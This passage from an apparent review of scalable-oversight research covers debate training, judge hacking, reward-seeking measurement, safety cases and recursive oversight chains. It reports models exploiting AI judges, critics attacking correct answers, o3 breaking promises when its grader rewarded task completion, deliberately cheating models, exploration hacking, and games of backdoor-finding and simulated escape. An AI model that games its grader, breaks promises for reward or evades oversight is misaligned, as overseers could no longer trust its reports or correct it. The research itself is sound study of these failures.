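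Average agreement also does not show that the same arguments sway both kinds of judge. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate and some AI judges less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two responses changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 14.7% of a much stronger MiniMax model's. People are sensitive to order too, but a debater trained against an AI judge would learn which order works on that judge. Researchers would have to show people the same debates to find out whether that order also works on them.

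On a factual question, an AI judge that makes different mistakes from a person can be useful, because each may catch some of the other's. On a question of value, a difference between their verdicts is harder to interpret. Suppose an AI judge ignores an appeal to Ruth's grief that would have made her choose the memorial. It may have avoided a bias she would want to lose, or it may have given too little weight to something she cares about. Researchers could ask Ruth which verdict she stands by, but that takes the human time that AI judges are supposed to save.

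## What happens when models are trained on the verdicts

A model rewarded according to a judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The theory of debate predicts that two strong players will still settle on honest answers. Researchers began testing this prediction with trained language models in 2023, and the most informative runs date from 2026.

### Training debaters to win

An attempt at Anthropic in 2023 found no significant gain in judges' accuracy. The first positive result came a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had tuned on people's verdicts from earlier experiments.

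At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers played each one out to the end of the debate, recorded how confident the judge became in that side, and trained the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence. After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the starting version. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although nobody had rewarded the debaters for making the judge more accurate. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

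Most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge hear both sides. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with debate. With double consultancy, in which two consultants never reply to each other, the judge was right 75% of the time. Single-turn debates, which left no room for replies, worked as well as two-turn debates.

Still, training against an opponent seems to have taught better habits. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as the untrained ones. Their success also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much more reliably than the consultants' did. The correlation between the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned what works on one judge.

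Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so their model defended the wrong answer half the time. The experiment could show that training produces more useful advocates, but not that it improves the answer a model gives first, and improving that answer is the main purpose of debate training.

### Debate against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether training on a judge's verdicts improves a model's first answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both answerer and critic on hard competition mathematics. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen. When it tried to solve the problems itself, it got about 66% right. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

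As before, the answerer earned r, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic earned 1 − r. The researchers compared this setup with training an answerer alone on the same judge's votes. They also trained a model using the true answers as the reward, which gives a rough upper limit on what a perfect judge could achieve. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

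| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered this share of the gap between an ordinary AI judge and the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% is much less certain than the formula suggests, because the formula divides one small difference by another. If the real peak with debate were 73.7%, the bottom of its reported 95% interval, the share would drop to 23%. If the real ceiling were 75.9%, the bottom of its interval, the share would rise to 66%. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics are overconfident, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

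### Why lasting accuracy matters more than the peak

Without a critic, the answerer's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked later and stayed near that level.

The table compares the methods at their peak accuracy, which the researchers found by checking against the true answers. A developer who had true answers would train on them instead. Without them, the developer sees only the judge's approval, which doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall. So a method that keeps its accuracy is more useful in practice than one with a slightly higher peak that the developer can't identify.

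Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if the judge accepts all the right answers and no wrong ones, and 0 if its verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects.

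In an invented example, 70 out of 100 answers are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. Later it accepts 68 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. Its approval rate has risen from 72% to 95%, but the MCC has fallen to 0.15. Right answers were at first three times as likely to be accepted as wrong ones (90% against 30%). Later they are only slightly more likely to be accepted (97% against 90%), so the model gains very little by being right.

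In the real runs, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one. Slower training may explain some of this difference. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the answerer. A model that changes more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses, and a single-player run slowed to match would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

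Experiments with a weakened judge give some evidence that the arguments matter. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. Its reliability held up best when it read a criticism and a rebuttal, less well with a criticism alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the answerer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge. This ordering is encouraging, but each additional turn leaves less training for first answers.

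Simpler remedies failed. When the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, as raters do in ordinary learning from human feedback, judge hacking began sooner. In preliminary runs, using a critic that did not train alongside the answerer worked no better than using no critic. This is hard to reconcile with Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, where optimising the critic made no clear difference. One possible reason is that training can produce new criticisms, whereas selection can only pick from those a model already writes.

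Kenton and colleagues also instructed the answerer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. With the weakened judge, this happened even when the critic was also told to mislead. But an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal acquired in training, so they call this a relatively mild test.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

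Debate did not work at first. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, while the answerer's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins regardless of the answer, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the answerer can't learn from it which answers are right.

The later runs therefore penalised criticisms that exceeded a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked about equally well. Irving and colleagues had proposed short statements in 2018 for much the same reason. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues now think that, with current models, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

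Another of their experiments helps to explain why. They froze the answerer and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So a critic can learn to recognise the truth and still struggle to convince the judge of it. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the judge responding to good refutations, which this judge often failed to do.

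Kenton and colleagues do not need the critic to be honest, because they keep only the answerer's first response when they deploy the model. They compare the ideal critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. By the end of training, their critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even when its instructions told it to. However, the answerer and the critic are the same network, so the model that users would get has also had a lot of practice arguing against correct answers. Tests of mathematical accuracy can't show whether that practice affects its behaviour elsewhere.

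### Did the game settle?

Kenton and colleagues matched versions of the answerer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic to see whether play had stabilized. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training run, and the answerer after about 40%. They saw no clear sign of cycling, which Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018.

Since the versions were only a twentieth of a run apart, these matches are evidence only of a local equilibrium, while the theorems are about a global one. The model trained on true answers began from the same starting point and became more accurate. Researchers could test whether a much better strategy was available by having this model play against the trained critic in front of the same judge. If it won more votes than the debate-trained answerer, debate training had missed a better strategy. Otherwise, the judge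 was not rewarding the extra accuracy.

### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained an answerer and a critic on mathematics with an AI judge. The answerer became more accurate there too, but judge hacking grew worse over training. The critic learned to make the judge reject correct solutions.

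Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because training compares different answers to the same question. Suppose a harsh critic cuts the approval rate of right answers from 90% to 30%, and that of wrong answers from 40% to 5%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but it still approves them more often than wrong ones, so training still favors them. The answerer keeps improving until that difference disappears, which seems to have happened in the pilot runs with no word limit.

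The two studies differed in several ways. Wells and colleagues used a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on easier problems, most of which it could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team had to weaken the model by capping its hidden reasoning at 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from the model learning to manage with less reasoning.

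The easy problems may also explain the critic's behaviour. When nearly every solution is correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so it can win only by attacking correct solutions. On the harder problems, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at the peak, so the critic had plenty of real errors to point out. If so, debate training could become less stable as the answerer improves. Researchers could test this by training on the harder problems until the answerer solves nearly all of them.

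### Does a stronger judge hold out longer?

Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it assesses. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang asked whether this gap determines how soon and how badly a judge fails, or whether the judge's own quality matters more. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using eight judges in twelve pairings, without a critic.

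The table shows results for the smaller model, which began at 33% accuracy. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
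| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally fooled less by the end. Across the twelve pairings, the correlation between AUC and the depth of judge hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But even the best judge in the table accepted three times as many wrong answers as it had at first.

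No pairing raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage. The larger model gained 5.4 points when the reward was based on the true answers, so it could have improved more than it did under the judges. The smaller model gained 2.2 points from true answers, which could be due to chance, so its failure to improve under some judges may reflect its own limits.

Wang reasoned that if the gap between judge and model matters most, a judge that is further ahead of its model should take longer to fail. In both of the comparisons planned in advance, it failed sooner. For example, the 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the smaller model than the 7B judge was of the larger one. But after about 26 steps, the 3B judge was accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, while the 7B judge took about 90 steps to reach that point.

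Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model in training, which is the reverse of the situation scalable oversight is meant for. Still, the results suggest that developers should test a judge on the task itself instead of relying on its size, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of the wrong answers.

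### Learning what the judge values, or learning to please the grader

Accuracy figures show whether a model gives right answers but not why. Suppose a model trained on Ruth's verdicts advises people to keep promises to the dead. It may have learned to give such promises weight, or it may have learned to predict what Ruth will reward. Either would lead it to give the same advice as long as Ruth is grading.

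Kenton and colleagues found a hint that pleasing a judge is easier to learn than mathematics. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at winning the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suspect this is because the judge makes similar errors on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this more directly. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be any process that scores the model's output. Their test changes that belief and observes what the model does:

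1. Researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers option A and some other party, such as users, prefers option B.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each chooses A.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

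grader gap = rate of A when (grader wants A, users want B) − rate of A when (grader wants B, users want A)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents need to describe a conflict between the two because, if they described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might follow it as a guess at what users want.

Højmark and colleagues, working with researchers at OpenAI, applied the test to the company's o3 model at four stages of a training run that included no safety training. They began with trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

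The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In each version of the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
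| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% shows that the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, though someone who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model had learned to value honesty.

The test also detected models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one model, the average gap on a question of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points, and in another it rose from 2 to 15. But the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to refine their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

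None of these models trained on debates, and there are arguments both ways about whether doing so would help. Kenton and colleagues hope that more accurate rewards will give models fewer chances to learn that winning approval differs from doing the job well. The results for the cheating models fit this, since training that rewarded cheating made them more sensitive to the grader. On the other hand, the instructions in debate training tell the answerer that it must convince a judge, and even a perfect judge would give the same reward to a model that cares about the answer and to one that cares only about the verdict. Running the contrastive test on a debate-trained model, and on one trained with the same judge but no critic, would show whether debate makes a difference.

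### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues, at UK AISI, set out in 2025 what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre and sends back a report. Their argument that this would be safe depends on four claims:

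1. Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Close to such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The 2026 runs partly support the claim about equilibrium. Play appeared to settle in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, and Buhl and colleagues accept diminishing returns from training as evidence of a local equilibrium. For a global equilibrium, they also require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the system is not missing large rewards from untried strategies. That evidence would have to rule out exploration hacking, such as a model withholding a good counterargument so that training can't reinforce it.

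They suggest several ways to look for such gaps, though none is yet robust. A developer could freeze the answerer and keep training the critic. If the answerer's reward hardly falls, the critic probably had no strong objections left to make. The developer could also take many samples from a trusted model and check how much the extra search raises the reward. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have since tried to build models that deliberately hold back on some topics in debate, which would give researchers known cases to study.

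The claim that the game rewards correct answers has weaker support. Debate did raise accuracy, but only after the researchers found rules that stopped the critic from dominating. The critic's success in the unrestricted runs shows that winning can have nothing to do with being right. Buhl and colleagues also had a different game in mind, prover-estimator debate, which has a theorem that the simple answerer–critic game lacks. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, describes the first end-to-end test of training with that protocol.

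The plan for keeping errors rare during use is to debate every answer and action and regularly retrain the system on the results. With a single-player judge, this could make the system less accurate, since more training eventually lowered accuracy in the runs by Kenton and colleagues. Accuracy lasted in their runs with debate, so that result is the most useful evidence for this part of the safety case. However, they tested it only on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and a research agent would meet unfamiliar work. Continued grading would also give a reward-seeking model a reason to keep behaving well, but only while it believed the grading continued.

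The claim that the setting can tolerate errors depends on how many bad actions a disaster would take, which no training run can establish. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, 1% of them are bad, and serious sabotage would need at least ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one session is below one in ten thousand. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 sessions and badly throughout the hundredth would have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues propose resetting the data centre after each session so that errors can't build up across sessions, but this wouldn't prevent sabotage within one session.

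Their safety case covers technical questions about AI research and explicitly excludes questions that involve value judgements. They chose this field partly because they expect people's judgements about it to be less systematically biased. Even in this field, they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest conditions to meet.

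## What tests of recursive schemes have found

The training runs of 2026 had one critic and a fixed judge. A recursive scheme needs more levels, with each generation of models helping to supervise the next. Researchers have mostly tested parts of this plan separately, by splitting a task into smaller ones, giving a judge trained helpers, or stacking one verdict on another.

### Summaries of summaries

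Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 at OpenAI to summarise whole novels. Reading one book took a labeller more than 12 hours, so people could hardly supervise this directly. Instead, a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of about a dozen, and continued until a single summary remained, usually three levels above the text. At every level, people wrote example summaries or picked the better of two, and the model trained on their choices. Because the model had already condensed the material, a labeller could judge a summary of many chapters in minutes.

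Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and just over 15% scored a 5. Summaries written by people sometimes got these scores too. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from one level to the next. These errors were hard to prevent because the rules had labellers compare each summary only with the text it was written from. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal. A summary at the next level that repeated the proposal would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers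 consult the book, but their models could read only short texts, and consulting the book would have complicated the labellers' work.

Errors at lower levels also damaged the verdicts. Labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on every level was no better than training on only the first dozen or so passages of each book and the summary that combined them. The last model trained on every level was worse than the one before it, and the team could not explain why.

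Some information disappears even if nobody makes a mistake. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds up through small details across a novel. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the book summary may omit a central theme.

### Critics that people trained

A critic can help a judge without anyone dividing up the task. When Saunders and colleagues showed labellers up to eight criticisms written by their model, the labellers found about 50% more flaws in summaries. To test whether people were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, other labellers wrote misleading summaries with a known flaw. People found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

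Their models could also recognise some bad answers without being able to say what was wrong with them. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but the researchers found no clear sign that this gap was closing. The gap matters for recursion because a judge can check a stated flaw but has to take an unexplained warning on trust.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), another OpenAI team, used reinforcement learning to train a critic for computer code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in programs and then rank criticisms of the code. Because the contractors knew which bugs a good criticism should mention, their verdicts on the critic were more reliable. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human reviews in 63% of comparisons. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent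 about 50 minutes on each review.

The critic also invented bugs. People working with it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Compared with the critic alone, they were no more thorough but reported fewer invented bugs, so they helped mainly by removing bugs it had invented.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a person who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than first rated. Without a criticism, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged. If it had flagged half of the answers, for example, people would have confirmed problems in 12% of all the answers.

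The critic's developers call it only the first step of recursive reward modelling. They did not test whether a model improves when trained on verdicts reached with the critic's help, because that would have meant running the whole training process both with and without the critic. They also warn that a critic may remove some human biases and add others of its own.

In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, in the pairings where a critic helped, the AI judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This improvement is useful in longer chains because an answer that a judge wrongly accepts can become material for the next level. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether a critic will help a given judge. In a recursive scheme, developers would have to repeat that test at each level, because the critic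 and the judge both change.

### Dividing an argument among strangers

Iterated amplification assumes that people can solve a large problem by combining answers from helpers who each see only a small part. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this on film reviews. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim was accepted only if every step passed.

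Judges made 2,722 judgements about the 49 arguments. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With one level of evidence, the method classified 65% of claims correctly, and with two levels 69%. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results, and other rules gave accuracies between 55% and 67% for the two-level arguments. Judges who evaluated the same step also disagreed widely.

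Even at its best setting, the two-level method accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims. You would expect a low acceptance rate when every step has to pass. A true four-step argument whose steps each have an 80% chance of passing will pass only 41% of the time.

Judges accepted false claims when the evidence against them was spread across the whole review. One such claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. Several remarks elsewhere in the review together made this clear, including one that a member of the group had finished college, but no short quotation was enough to show it. A judge with the full review would probably have noticed the error.

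Ought's *Factored Cognition* project also included a relay in which programmers worked on mathematical puzzles. In a discussion of *solving math problems by relay*, a participant recalled a problem about primes that clearly needed a fast primality test, which somebody could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The method works well for parts that can be separated like this. Hubinger notes that amplification needs a person who can always find easier sub-tasks, and that it will fall short if hard problems take flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce.

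### Judging the critique of a critique

If checking an answer is easier than producing one, checking a criticism might be easier than writing one, and so on at each higher level. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates and questions from Chinese exams. Some participants answered a question. Others read two such answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third group read two critiques along with the original answers, and did the same.

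Accuracy rose at each level in all five exams. That alone does not show that the task became easier, since people at higher levels could also read everyone else's work. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the results with majority votes that took about the same total effort:

| Exam (64 questions each) | One person's answer | Better of two lower-level votes | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
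| English | 49.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The advantage over the better vote ranges from zero to four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. A third level of critique beat the votes by about four points in English and three in mathematics, the two subjects where it was tried. These results are encouraging, but voting alone would have produced most of the improvement over a single person's answer.

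For oversight, the more important test is whether people can judge models that are better than they are. Wen and colleagues gave the same participants harder questions, with answers and critiques written by two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model:

| Exam and model | Person alone | Reading answers | Reading critiques | Reading critiques of critiques | AI's own accuracy at that last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
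| Mathematics, 7B | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 51% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% | 64% |
| English, 7B | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% | 65% |
| English, 72B | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% | 68% |

People did far better with the model's work than without it. Most of the gain came from reading the answers, and the last level lowered accuracy in three of the four rows. At that level, people were at most four points more accurate than the AI critiques they read, and in one row they were slightly less accurate.

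The researchers also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because identical answers leave a critic nothing to compare. But a supervisor most needs help with questions the model consistently gets wrong, where every level is likely to repeat the same mistake.

When AI models did all the work, extra levels of oversight rarely helped. One reason is that the models tended to go along with answers that agreed with each other. As a critic, Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 98.4% of the time after reading two right answers, 1.1% of the time after reading two wrong ones, and 55.5% of the time after reading one of each.

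### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose five models form a chain, each supervising the next, and each link works 95% of the time. If the links fail independently, the chance that all five work is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Independence means that a failure at one link doesn't change the chance of failure at another. If the failures never coincided, the chain would work 75% of the time, and if they always coincided, 95%. Shared weaknesses can therefore make the estimate that assumes independence too pessimistic. The larger danger is that reliability falls below 95% further along the chain. If each link were five points less reliable than the one before, the chain would work only 44% of the time. The book summaries give some reason to expect such a decline, because poor work at lower levels made higher levels harder to judge.

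EleutherAI, an open research group, measured a similar decline when GPT-3 solved nested arithmetic problems one step at a time. It got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it answered directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2% right. Breaking up the problem helped, but not enough to keep the answers reliable.

A chain of overseers differs from a long calculation because its designer can choose the number of links. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out when extra links help. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent trying to get past it, and give both players Elo ratings, as in chess:

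P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. These ratings measure skill at the particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability separately, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' replies. They then estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability.

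In their chain, a trusted model guards against a slightly stronger one. If the trusted model succeeds, the stronger model becomes the next guard. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each link, as in the example above.

With invented numbers, suppose the final model is 800 points above the first guard in general ability. Skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the game favours the guard by 400 points when the players are equally able:

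| Links | Difference in general ability at each link | Guard's chance at each link | Chance that every link works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps make each link less likely to fail, but each extra link adds another chance of failure. Four links are best here, but even then the chain fails two times out of three. If the game did not favour the guard at equal ability, a single link would be best.

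Engels and colleagues applied the model to four games, with a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first guard and the final model. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. The debate estimate is only 1.7 percentage points above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so the debate rate is not directly comparable with the other three.

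The results for single debates were more encouraging. On three of four question sets, more capable models were better judges, while the debaters' ratings barely changed with their general ability. Engels and colleagues expected this, because a more able debater may be arguing for either side. In the backdoor game, by contrast, general ability helped the attacker more than the guard.

In this study, the researchers measured single games between models they had told to deceive, then calculated, without training a chain of models, how one would behave. They acknowledge that the links in a real chain may depend on each other in ways that make errors grow or shrink. Their formula also gives too little support for the step from winning a game to trusting the loser. One correct verdict does not make the debaters fit to supervise anything, since their fitness would depend on what they learn from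 thousands of verdicts, which the formula leaves out.

### Can a value judgement be split up?

Combining chapter summaries requires shortening and connecting them, and the summaries contain most of the information needed to do that. But when a question involves a trade-off between two goods, combining the separate answers about each good can be the whole difficulty.

Suppose Ruth asks one helper about the memorial and another about the clinic. The first says the memorial would mean a great deal to her brother's widow and to the village. The second says the money would probably save four children. Both are right, but Ruth still doesn't know how to weigh a promise against four lives. She could ask a third helper how much a promise to the dead matters, but that helper would need to know the alternative. For Ruth, the promise easily outweighs a new car but may not outweigh a child's life. If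 the helpers score the promise at eight out of ten and the clinic at nine, somebody still has to decide whether their scales match, which requires answering the original question.

Splitting the question can also produce a result that none of the helpers would accept. Suppose Ruth divides the £20,000 into 200 lots of £100 and asks a different copy of herself about each lot, on the assumption that the rest goes to the memorial. A £19,900 memorial looks the same as a £20,000 one, while £100 buys useful medicine, so every copy sensibly chooses the clinic. Together, their choices leave nothing for the memorial and break Ruth's promise, although each copy thought it was keeping it. Splitting the question lost the promise, just as it lost the resentment in the novel.

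Ruth could avoid this by first asking how small the memorial could be and still honour the promise. If the answer is £8,000, she can set that aside and give the clinic the rest. But she has to see the danger before she can choose the right sub-question, and none of the 200 copies can warn her.

Some trade-offs can be safely split into parts. A council that has already decided how much to spend to prevent one road injury can ask helpers to estimate the cost and the injuries prevented at each junction, then do the arithmetic. This works because somebody made the value judgement earlier, as a whole, and the same rate applies at every junction. Ruth has no such rate for promises, and may not think one exists.

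The closest evidence comes from Ought's experiments with film reviews. In one review, Ebert spent a paragraph describing the small humiliations of a film's main character. The paragraph as a whole praised the film, but no single sentence did, so short quotations could not convey the praise. Ought expected larger trees of claims to help. But its judges were trying to identify the reviewer's opinion, which the expert could confirm by reading the review. Weighing two goods is a different task, and nobody can plant a known mistake in Ruth's answer the way the contractors planted bugs in code.

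An experiment could still test whether splitting a question into parts changes the verdict. Researchers could ask people to settle a trade-off as a whole, then weeks later lead them through the same choice in separate parts. If a person's two answers differed, the researchers could show that person both and ask which one they stand by.

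## What happens on contested and moral questions

Ruth and her brother's widow might disagree about the £20,000 because they have different figures for what the clinic can do with the money, or because they give the promise different weight. Only a disagreement about the figures has a right answer to check a verdict against. People have judged debates about disputed facts, but AI models were the only judges in the debate experiments on disputed values described here.

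### Facts that people feel strongly about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after three rounds of argument by GPT-4o. Of these people, 34 held mainstream views and 34 were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. Both sides could cite web pages, and the researchers supplied misinformation sites to whoever had to defend the false answer. The consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer.

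| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, where the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about seven points from debate, so the larger gap does not show that debate works better on people with mainstream views. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time and sceptics 60.9%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident AI adviser.

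Debate also made judges' confidence slightly more realistic. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

The comparison with consultancy is probably biased in favour of debate. The researchers ran consultancy first, then chose 51 of the 68 participants to judge debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were more practised and more careful as a result. They started out only slightly more accurate, but careful people may learn more from an exchange.

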